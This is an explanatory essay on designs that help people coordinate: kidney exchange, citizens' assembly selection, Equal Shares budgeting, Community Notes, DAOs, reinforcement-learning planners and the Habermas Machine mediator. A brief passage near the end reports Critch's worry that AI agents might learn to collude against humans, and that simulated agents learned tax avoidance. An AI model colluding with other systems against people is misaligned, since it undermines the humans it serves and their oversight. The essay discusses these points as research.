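The surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed kidney swaps in 1986, and South Korean doctors were doing them by 1991. The economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver later worked out how to organise swaps among many patient-donor pairs, building on a 1974 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf about trading goods such as houses. They published their design in 2004 and helped transplant surgeons in New England set up a regional programme the same year. American law bans payment for organs, and Congress confirmed only in 2007 that a swap isn't a payment.

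No trial has compared hospitals that use such an algorithm with hospitals that don't, so it is hard to say how many of these transplants doctors would have arranged by hand. The best-known estimate, which originally came from an economic model of the American market, is of the gains that hospitals are still missing. *Enhancing kidney transplantation through multi-agent kidney exchange programs* (2025) puts the possible increase in transplants from better pooling at 30 to 63 per cent, and adds that individual hospitals still coordinate most of the transplants.

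A small example shows why a hospital might not pool its patients. Hospital X has two patient-donor pairs who can swap with each other. Hospital Y has two pairs who can't, but each could swap with a different one of X's pairs. If X arranges its own swap, two patients get kidneys. If the hospitals pool their pairs, four do. But X treats two patients either way, and pooling takes time and paperwork. If X doesn't submit its pairs, a matching algorithm can't match them with Y's.

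Some planned swaps also fall through. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) lists causes including illness, pregnancy, death, scheduling conflicts, and laboratory tests that contradict the computer's prediction of a match.

### Choosing the members of a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who discuss a public question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people, and those who volunteer are usually better educated and more interested in politics than average. To correct for this, organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age and education, so volunteers can't all have the same chance of selection. For example, if 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that must have ten of each, a graduate has a one in eight chance of selection and a non-graduate has a one in two chance.

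When a panel must meet many overlapping quotas, a careless selection procedure can leave a volunteer with an unusual combination of characteristics almost no chance of being chosen. Bailey Flanigan and four colleagues published a remedy in *Nature* in August 2021. Their algorithm considers only panels that meet every quota and designs a lottery over them that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the next-lowest, and so on. It then draws a panel from that lottery.

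Organisers had used the algorithm to select more than 40 assemblies before the paper came out. Brett Hennig, one of the five researchers, had co-founded the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such assemblies. According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), the German citizens' assembly on nutrition also used the algorithm.

Flanigan's team ran the new algorithm and an older one on data from ten real assemblies, and the new one spread the chances of selection much more evenly. This is good evidence that the algorithm makes the lottery fairer, but the comparison didn't measure whether fairer lotteries lead to better recommendations or greater public trust. The Irish assembly whose work led to a referendum and legal abortion met several years before the algorithm existed, so its results can't be credited to the algorithm.

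The method also gives some volunteers a reason to lie. In the example, a graduate who claims not to be one raises her chance of selection from one in eight to ten in 21. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) says unequal chances create such incentives, and tries to limit them while allowing for members who drop out. Healthy Democracy and MASS LBP, which run assemblies, supplied data for a related study of dropouts, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025). Even a well-chosen panel may have little power, because assemblies' decisions aren't always binding (*From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026).

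### Dividing a town's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a town's money. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so one large group can take nearly all of it. The Method of Equal Shares instead divides the budget equally among voters on paper, and each voter's share can go only to projects they voted for. This method considers popular projects first and funds a project only if its supporters have enough left between them to pay for it.

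Suppose eight voters share €1,200, or €150 each. Five of them vote for a €600 playground, four of those five also vote for a €500 fountain, and the other three voters want only a €400 bus shelter. The usual rule funds the playground and the fountain, and the other three voters get nothing. Under Equal Shares, each supporter of the playground pays €120 and has €30 left. The fountain's four supporters have only €120 between them, too little to fund it. The other three voters have €450 and can pay for the shelter. Every voter gets one project they voted for, though €200 remains unspent. Towns usually deal with leftover money by increasing the voters' notional shares until no other project fits the real budget.

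Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron released their first paper on the method in November 2019, and the Polish town of Wieliczka first used it on 26 April 2023. The researchers did much of the promotion themselves. Peters maintains a website that explains the method and directs towns to free software for it, and the Polish government's portal for local authorities hosts Skowron's slides, *Metoda Równych Udziałów*.

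In Wieliczka, 6,586 people voted on how to spend a million zloty. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) applied both Equal Shares and the usual rule to the ballots. Under Equal Shares, 18 per cent of voters got none of the projects they had chosen, compared with 28 per cent under the usual rule. The team includes the inventors of Equal Shares, but anyone with the ballots can check the calculation. The comparison assumes that people would have proposed and voted for the same projects under either rule.

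Half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and the method can do little for such a voter if that project loses. When the Polish town of Świecie adopted the method five months later, it required everyone to vote for at least three projects, as *Świecie 2023* explains.

The Swiss town of Aarau used Equal Shares in June 2023, after a laboratory experiment helped it choose its ballot and voting rule. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the fullest evaluation in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, though they also helped design the vote. Equal Shares funded 17 of the 33 projects, where the usual rule would have funded seven. The researchers surveyed residents before and after the vote. Among those they could match across the two surveys, the share who thought Equal Shares the fairer rule rose from 45 to 89 per cent. But only 808 people answered the later survey,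 compared with 3,593 for the earlier one, and those who did may have liked the process more than most.

The researchers also found that only 53 per cent of voters understood how the rule calculates the winners, and that 41 per cent thought it fair that popular projects don't easily get funding. The third most popular project, a "Wild bees' paradise", lost because it would have taken 40 per cent of the budget. By the end of 2024, residents had carried out nine of the 17 winning projects. Another five had an extension, and three had proved impossible, mostly because they were impractical or cost too much.

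### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, write corrections that may appear under misleading posts. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Other contributors rate each note, and at first the notes with the most "helpful" ratings appeared. But contributors tended to favor notes by people on their own political side, so the company switched to what it calls a bridging algorithm.

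The algorithm models each rating using three factors: how generous the rater usually is, how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's slant, and how helpful the note is apart from that. It estimates all three from the full set of ratings and publishes a note only if its helpfulness estimate is high enough. In a simplified version, 90 left-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The note has 90 per cent approval, but because viewpoint explains the whole split, it scores only 0.5, the midpoint between 100 per cent approval on the left and zero on the right. A note that 70 per cent of each side finds helpful scores 0.7 and ranks higher.

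Twitter's own team described the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022) and thanked an advisory board of academics who study misinformation and online communities. The underlying mathematics was already common in film recommendation systems. Twitter did not need to persuade an outside institution, since it owned the platform and could change the rule at will. Meta and TikTok have since introduced their own community moderation.

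Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of Community Notes from 40,078 posts made in 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a published note with a combination of several posts that did not, chosen to match its pattern of views, likes and reposts before the note appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46 per cent. Reposts over a post's whole life fell by only 12 per cent, which implies that about three quarters of them had already happened when the note appeared.

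Many notes come too late or never appear. In reviewing earlier studies, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites an average wait of 15 hours, by which time a post has usually reached 80 per cent of its audience. It also cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never got one that raters judged helpful. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the share of notes that raters judged helpful fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. In the same paper's tests of X's public code on simulated ratings, a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

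That weakness comes from requiring each note to have support from both sides, which makes the system valuable but also lets either side block a note. The review cites a study that found accurate notes were least likely to appear on the most polarising subjects, such as national elections. An AI governance body with a similar rule might also find it easiest to act on the questions that divide its members least.

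### Contracts that run themselves

Critch's own example of a technical insight that changes how people cooperate was the smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single one controls. The parties agree on a condition and put money into the program, which they can get back only as the code allows. When the condition is met, the program pays out automatically, so strangers can trade without trusting each other or a court.

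The computer scientist Nick Szabo described smart contracts in 1994, but they became widely usable only when the Ethereum blockchain started in 2015. Programmers and investors built Ethereum themselves, and people now use it to trade digital assets without a central exchange. Smart contracts can therefore support new kinds of exchange, but the studies considered here don't measure how much more people cooperate as a result.

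There is more evidence about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which smart contracts hold the common funds and count the members' votes. Members usually get one vote for each digital token they own. An early one, The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016. An attacker then used a flaw in its code to take about a third of the money. The code had run exactly as written, and people had to reverse the theft by agreement among themselves. Most of the Ethereum community chose to rewrite the shared record, while a minority refused and kept running the old version.

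DAOs have also found it hard to spread power widely. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found voting power highly concentrated in all four DAOs it studied. According to *QOC DAO* (2025), analyses have found many DAOs in which fewer than ten participants hold over half the votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a study of 872 DAOs in which insiders, such as founders and developers, had enough votes on average to decide matters alone in 7.5 per cent of them.

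*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that most token holders don't vote at all. Low turnout makes the concentration of voting power worse. If one investor owns 10 per cent of the tokens and the holders of only a tenth of the rest vote, she outvotes them by 10 to 9. Many DAOs let members delegate their votes to someone more active, but the same paper finds that this often increases inequality. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, also blames delegation, as well as staking (locking up tokens) and rules that make holders register tokens before voting. Designers had introduced all three to improve security or participation.

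Two AI developers could each put a deposit into a smart contract and forfeit it for releasing a model too early. This would enforce the penalty in the game with Careful and Fast developers without a court. But the contract relies on someone to report whether a developer finished its tests, and if that report is false, the contract will automatically punish the wrong party.

### How long adoption took

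| Design | Theory | First use | Who pushed for it | What else it needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney exchange algorithm | 1974 for trading goods, 2004 for kidneys | 2004 | Economists and transplant surgeons | Shared medical data and a change in the law |
| Assembly selection | 2021 | Before publication | Computer scientists and assembly organisers | Data from real assemblies |
| Equal Shares | 2019 | 2023 | The researchers and a few town councils | Public explanation and new ballot rules |
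| Bridging algorithm | 2022 | By 2022 | The platform's own staff | Thousands of volunteer raters |
| Smart contracts | 1994 | 2015 | Programmers and investors | A working blockchain |

Four of these designs came into use within about four years, but that figure depends partly on where the count starts. Kidney exchange took 30 years, counting from Shapley and Scarf. The last step before adoption was fast because the researchers were working on a problem that an institution already had and wanted to solve. Smart contracts took longest, and they were proposed before they had users.

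Critch is right that institutions sometimes lack a technique, since no surgeon could find the best combination of swaps among hundreds of pairs by hand. But most of these researchers worked with surgeons, organisers or officials on a specific problem, the kind of research Christiano said he preferred. Critch's algorithmic social contract does not yet have such a partner.

### Designs that institutions have turned down

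Looking only at adopted designs makes adoption seem easier than it is. The five cases don't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the voting rules and mechanisms that researchers proposed but no institution adopted.

Equal Shares gives a rough idea of how wide the gap between research and adoption can be. *Election Results*, on the method's website, lists three votes that used it, all from 2023. The list is incomplete, but Europe had more than 5,000 participatory budgeting schemes by 2019, so even 30 votes would be under 1 per cent. Lack of evidence only partly explains this low uptake. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recalculated the results of 35 votes in the city using Equal Shares and found that it did better on every measure of fairness he studied, with a small loss in total satisfaction.

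Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, describes a vicious circle in which politicians won't try an alternative to majority voting without evidence from real votes, and there is no such evidence until somebody tries it. He adds that politicians have learned to manipulate majority voting to their advantage and see any alternative as a threat. He advocates the alternatives, and simpler explanations, such as the effort of teaching voters a new rule, probably account for some of the delay.

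In a 2011 referendum, Britain rejected electing members of parliament by the alternative vote, the elimination rule from the lunch example, with 68 per cent voting against it. When 22 voting theorists at a 2010 workshop marked the rules they approved of, ten marked the alternative vote and none marked Britain's existing system. But the Conservative Party, which expected to lose seats under the new rule, campaigned against it, and most voters weren't convinced that they needed it.

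### Whether AI developers and states are in a similar position

In most of the successful cases, adoption was easier because an authority wanted the design and could introduce it, the people it disadvantaged gave up little, and people could check the result.

| Setting | Willing authority | What the losers give up | Whether others can check the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney exchange | Hospitals and transplant regulators | Very little, since an unmatched pair is no worse off | Yes |
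| Assembly selection | The organisers | A better chance of a seat | Yes, except for volunteers' claims about themselves |
| Equal Shares | The town council | A favourite project | Yes, from the ballots |
| Community Notes | The company | Some of a post's audience | Yes, since the code and ratings are public |
| Smart contracts | None needed, since users opt in | Possibly everything they put in | Only for events on the blockchain |
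| Rival AI developers in one country | Their government, if it chooses to act | Possibly their lead and their investors | Partly |
| Rival states | None | Possibly military and economic strength | Not yet for what data centres compute |

The biggest difference between Aarau's vote and coordination among AI developers is in the stakes. Aarau's whole budget came to about 29 Swiss francs per voter, and the supporters of the bee garden could try again another year. A developer that slows down while its rivals don't may never catch up. A government could compel the developers in its own country, and research on verification may eventually let states check each other's data centres, but neither would make the losses small.

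Who bears the losses also matters. Aarau's council could give up the bee garden because others had proposed it, and X's staff could reduce the audience of other people's posts. The better design often went unused when the people deciding stood to lose by it, as many British politicians did in 2011, or had nothing to gain, as with hospitals that keep their patients to themselves. In a race between AI developers or states, the parties who must accept a limit are the ones who would lose by it. Five successes and a few refusals can't prove a rule, but they give little reason to expect rivals to adopt a mechanism just because it is well designed.

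The designs would transfer more easily to decisions that one organisation controls. An AI company could use Flanigan's algorithm to choose members of the public for a panel on its chatbot's rules, or a bridging algorithm to find rules that opposing groups accept. The company would be the authority willing to adopt the design and would risk little by doing so, but its choice wouldn't bind a competitor.

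Kidney exchange is the closest parallel to a bargain between rivals, because all participants must consent and nobody can enforce their promises. Performing the operations simultaneously solves this problem because no one has to donate first. Developers or states could similarly divide an agreement into small steps that they take at the same moment, such as each opening one data centre to inspectors, so that cheating at any step gains little. But a kidney exchange is finished in a day and cannot be reversed, whereas a country that has paused AI development can resume it at any time.

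## What multi-agent reinforcement learning can teach about human institutions

Simulation could supply some of the evidence politicians want before they try a new rule, because researchers can test the rule on learning programs millions of times without harming anybody. Researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) for this in two ways. They change one condition at a time in a simulated society to see when cooperation fails, or they add a program, called a planner, that searches for rules under which the participants do better. The results are useful to human institutions only if people respond to the rules much as the simulated participants do.

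### When learning agents cooperate

In the game with Careful and Fast developers, each side makes a single choice. But cooperation usually takes many small actions at different times and places, none of which amounts to cooperating or refusing to on its own. Researchers call a conflict of interest that unfolds this way a sequential social dilemma. They simulate one by programming a small world, attaching rewards to events in it, and letting agents learn for themselves what to do.

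A much-studied example is Clean Up, a simple video game for five players. A player earns a point for each apple picked in an orchard, but apples grow only while a river elsewhere on the map is fairly clean, and pollution keeps building up. Nobody can clean and pick at the same time, so each player would like the others to do the cleaning.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary self-interested agents don't learn to cooperate in such games. Earlier researchers had found several ways to change the agents so that they cooperate, such as penalising an agent whose score gets too far above the average. But nobody had checked any of these models against people playing Clean Up.

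Hughes and colleagues had 120 people play a game that involved cleaning. In one condition, each player had a different colour, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players all looked alike to each player. People cleaned more and earned more when others could identify them.

The researchers then gave the agents a penalty that represents concern for reputation. An agent loses between 2.4 and 3 points for each unit by which its cleaning falls below the group's average, and between 0.16 and 0.2 points for each unit above it, so the penalty for doing too little is about 15 times as large. Like the people, these agents cleaned more when they were identifiable. They also took turns at the river, as people did, although they could have divided it into territories. The turn-taking is better evidence that the agents resemble people than the effect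 of anonymity is, because the researchers had set out to reproduce the effect of anonymity but had not programmed the agents to take turns.

The simulation was more useful for ruling out other models than for showing that people tend to cooperate more when others can see what they do, which psychologists already knew. Hughes and colleagues argue that most of the earlier ways of getting agents to cooperate in Clean Up would work just as well if the players were anonymous. Someone designing a real institution from those models might have wrongly concluded that its members didn't need to know who was contributing.

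Simulations can also produce unexpected ideas. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which "silly rules", norms with no obvious purpose, made it easier for agents to learn to comply with norms, which benefited the whole group. We would need an experiment with people to know whether such rules have the same effect on them.

### How a planner learns

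When researchers add a planner, the participants learn to do well under the rules while the planner learns which rules best achieve a goal, such as the highest total income. The researchers choose the goal. Training typically goes as follows:

1. The participants practise under many random rules until they respond sensibly to whatever rule they face.
2. The planner sets a rule.
3. The participants play under it and adjust their behaviour to get more reward.
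4. The planner receives a score for how well the outcome meets the goal, and adjusts its choice of rules to raise the score.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until neither side improves much.

The practice matters because each side's learning disrupts the other's. If the participants were still beginners, they might work very little under a tax, and the planner couldn't tell whether the tax had discouraged them or they hadn't learned to work yet. Later the two sides adapt to each other. In one simulation that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, a planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to penalising defection once so many agents cooperated that the rewards became expensive.

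The training loop can work as intended and still produce a bad rule for people. Suppose simulated workers earn €10 an hour and work ten hours a day when there is no tax, and one hour less for every 10 percentage points of tax. A planner that maximises revenue will choose a 50 per cent tax, which raises €25 a day from each worker. But if real people work two hours less for every 10 points, they will stop working at 50 per cent, and the tax will raise nothing. A 25 per cent tax would raise the most from them, €12.50 a day each. Training would not reveal the mistake, because 50 per cent does raise the most revenue from the simulated workers.

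### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of loop to search for income tax rates. Its agents lived in a small virtual world where they could gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some earned more than others from building. The planner set tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and each agent received an equal share of the revenue.

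The researchers first tried the method on a simpler economy, where each agent makes one decision and economists can already calculate the best tax using Emmanuel Saez's formula. The planner's tax closely matched the formula's. In the virtual world, the formula works less well because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. When the tax on the top earner rose, that agent bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less too.

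| Goal | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 agents | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average well-being, with more weight on the poor | Over 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | Over 12% | 8.6% |

The planner achieved this even though the agents learned on their own to avoid tax by shifting income between years. But the gains were smaller with ten agents than with four, and a real economy has millions of people.

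The agents were also rational by design. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ranking of the taxes depends on how the researchers define welfare and on nobody responding in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, the simulated builders couldn't emigrate or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues said their results weren't ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), explicitly declines to endorse its learned policies for that purpose.

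### A redistribution rule that people voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained their planner on imitations of people. In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player always receives ten coins, and the other three receive equal amounts, between two and ten coins each. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each does best by contributing nothing. But if all four have ten coins and contribute everything, each ends the round with 16.

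The researchers used data from several thousand games to train neural networks to play and vote like the human players. The planner then learned a rule designed to win these simulated players' votes. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in further paid rounds.

| Rival to the learned rule | Share of votes for the learned rule |
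| --- | --- |
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| A rule learned from purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by a trained human referee | 63.3% |

The first three comparisons involved 2,508 people. The learned rule is most similar to the one based on fractions, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal games, where one player had ten coins and the others had either two or four each, it won 47.4 per cent of the votes against the rule based on fractions, which wasn't reliably different from half.

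It is hard to keep the richest player contributing. Suppose that player puts in five of their ten coins and each of the others puts in both of their two. The fund grows to 17.6 coins. Under the rule based on fractions, each of the others gets back about 5 coins, while the rich player gets back about 2.5. That is half of what the rich player put in, so they may well stop contributing.

The comparison, which involved 736 people, tested a planner that had learned from unrealistic, self-interested players. This planner paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the poorer players, did worse. But when all four had the same number of coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular. Modeling players as self-interested was therefore good enough for the equal game but misleading when players had unequal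 amounts.

Koster and colleagues warn that a planner trained to win majority votes could favour the many at the expense of the few. They present the method as a way to develop proposals and want elected representatives to remain in charge of implementing policies.

### Rearranging who is connected to whom

A planner can also change who interacts with whom while leaving the payoffs alone. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), groups of 16 people played 15 rounds on a network. Each round, a player cooperated with either all of their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1. The planner, which had trained on bots fitted to human data, then suggested links to add or remove, which the players could refuse.

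| Who suggested changes to the links | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 11 | 42.8% |
| A program choosing at random | 13 | 57.0% |
| A hand-written rule that put cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| The learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent, and only the learned planner raised it. Earlier researchers had tried to protect cooperators by separating them from defectors. The learned planner instead moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and it became quicker to cut their links as the game went on. Defectors still earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so short-term self-interest alone can't explain people's willingness to cooperate.

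McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied the planner's strategy. For example, it suggested cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. With 224 new participants, the rule worked about as well as the neural-network planner. This is a good way to use MARL to design institutions, because people can read, criticise and adopt the rule without trusting the program that found it.

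Researchers can also find good strategies without a learning program. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) used simple hand-written bots to influence people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. Their game was different, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

### Shared resources and language models

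*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of sharing out an exhaustible pool of 200 units among four players, with 640 people taking part in total. Each round, players received units from the pool and chose how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never hold more than 200. If each player receives 50 units, they can refill the pool every round by returning about 36 each and keeping 14. If they all keep everything, each gets 50 once and the game ends.

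When the pool was shared equally, only 5 per cent of groups reached the last of the 40 rounds with all four players still active. Giving players units in proportion to what they had just returned kept the pool going to the end in 60 per cent of groups, but never with all four players still active, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

The learned planner sustained the pool in 65 per cent of groups, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. Players kept about 150 per cent more in total than under the best hand-designed rule. The planner often excluded players, usually for a short time, and varied how much it gave them according to how much was left in the pool. The simulated players had predicted new participants' behaviour very well. The researchers also wrote a simpler version of the planner's rule, which sustained the pool as well and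 was more popular with players.

Some newer work doesn't use human data. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner for networks where people draw on several overlapping pools, then turns the planner's strategy into readable rules. But its simulated participants follow a standard formula for copying more successful participants, so the rules still need testing on people.

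Researchers can also fill a simulated society with language models. These can respond to a law or a speech in ordinary language, which an agent trained only to pick apples can't do. But a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the classic cooperation experiments, so a model that reproduces their results may be repeating them rather than predicting what people would do. A fairer test is to have the model predict how people will respond to an untried rule, as the imitation players did in the shared-pool experiment.

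### From an online game to an institution

Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such simulations are valid only to the extent that the model is plausible and fits the data well. When researchers fitted simulated players to human behaviour, the rules they found did work for new people. But these people were recruited online to play the same game for small sums, an average of $11.79 for less than half an hour in the study by McKee and colleagues. These results don't establish that the rules would work in a different game, or for officials who answer to voters and expect to deal with each other for decades.

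Good imitations also need a lot of data. Koster and colleagues had records from about 4,000 participants before they tested their redistribution rule. Nobody has thousands of records of how rival governments respond to limits on AI training, so a researcher simulating those governments would have to assume how they behave. The redistribution experiment showed that assuming pure self-interest can work badly when the parties are unequal, as states are.

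A planner also needs the authority to apply its rule. In the redistribution and shared-pool games, it controlled the money. Nobody has that authority over rival states, though a national regulator or an online platform company may have it in its own domain. A platform could also collect plenty of data and test a proposed rule on volunteers before adopting it. Learned planners are therefore more likely to help an institution govern its own members than to help rivals reach an agreement.

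### What the research teaches

Critch scored MARL low for its direct help to existential safety because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate on competitive tasks, which might prevent conflicts between fleets from harming people. But he worried that machines might also learn to collude against humans.

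He thought more highly of what MARL teaches the people who work on it, who see for themselves how hard it is to make a system of several agents behave well. This matters to him because he thinks most of the existential risk from AI comes from the complex behaviour of such systems and from people underestimating that complexity. The experiments give his view some support. Ordinary agents in Clean Up, each trying to earn more apples, let the river become polluted, and simulated taxpayers found a way to avoid tax that no one had taught them. But a researcher could probably learn this lesson from a short project, so it supports including MARL in a safety researcher's training more than making a career of it.

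One commenter on Critch's post hoped that experiments with learning agents would reveal damaging kinds of coordination in time for regulators to prevent them. The experiments are less likely to do this if Christiano is right that reasonably aligned AI systems will coordinate much as humans do.

In the redistribution experiment, simulated players that maximised their own reward responded to the same rules differently from people, which gives some reason to doubt that all AI systems will coordinate as people do. But Christiano was talking about systems that act for people. If a rich player's faithful AI representative knew that its owner felt cheated, it would probably stop contributing too.

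A more direct test would be to have the kinds of AI systems that companies deploy play these games on behalf of human owners, and see whether cooperation breaks down under the same conditions as it does among people. Agents that learn Clean Up from scratch can't settle this, because language models first learn from human writing. The answer may also change over time, because that early learning may matter less the more companies train their systems by trial and error for reward.

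## AI systems that help people negotiate and reach agreement

A newer line of coordination research uses language models, the programs behind chatbots. Because these models can read and write ordinary language, researchers no longer have to reduce a dispute to votes, bids or a game with coins. They have used the models to draft statements that a divided group can accept and to search for deals between parties who want different things. Some also hope to use them as trusted intermediaries, which would examine one party's secrets and tell the other only what it needs to know.

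### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested of these systems is the Habermas Machine, which comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In this system, though, the members of a group never talk to each other. It works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room and then proposes something they might all accept. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure is as follows:

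1. Each of about five people spends five minutes writing an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. A language model turns the opinions into many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on people's earlier choices, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the statements that come out on top.
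5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 with the critiques added, and the members choose between the old winner and the new one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, reports that this election does more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorse.

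The Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, is one suitable voting rule. When three options form a majority cycle, as the three release rules did in the earlier example, it in effect ignores the narrowest majority. In that example, the narrowest majority preferred Licence to Open, so Open would win. Unlike the Borda count, the method also copes with the near-duplicate candidates that a language model tends to produce.

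### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, most of whom the team recruited through an online platform. To compare the system with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

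Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided, using the gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed. A wider gap means less division, and it widened by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is the same as one person changing sides in one in five groups. Among 372 people who only read each other's opinions, the gap didn't change.

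Private mediation may produce this effect even without AI, since groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

The critiques seem to have given minorities more influence. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. But group members were more likely to move towards the majority's view than away from it.

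In April and May 2023, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit didn't shift. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and it was a research exercise rather than part of a government decision. Its members gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, unlike a company or state that endorses a limit on AI training.

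### Critics and missing trials

Several critics object to the aim of the system more than to its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, voting rule and target each reflect a view about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

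 As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also notes, however, the system did incorporate dissent instead of simply siding with majorities.

The objection to seeking consensus is strong when people can keep disagreeing without harm, but weaker for common rules, such as a limit on training. For rivals, a more important criticism is that private mediation gives people no chance to build relationships with each other, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues' system also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

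AI can also help people who are talking directly to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested rewordings during online political arguments. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly. Both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy they were discussing.

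There appears to be no published independent replication of the Habermas Machine experiments, and no published trial in which a government used the system to reach a decision. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

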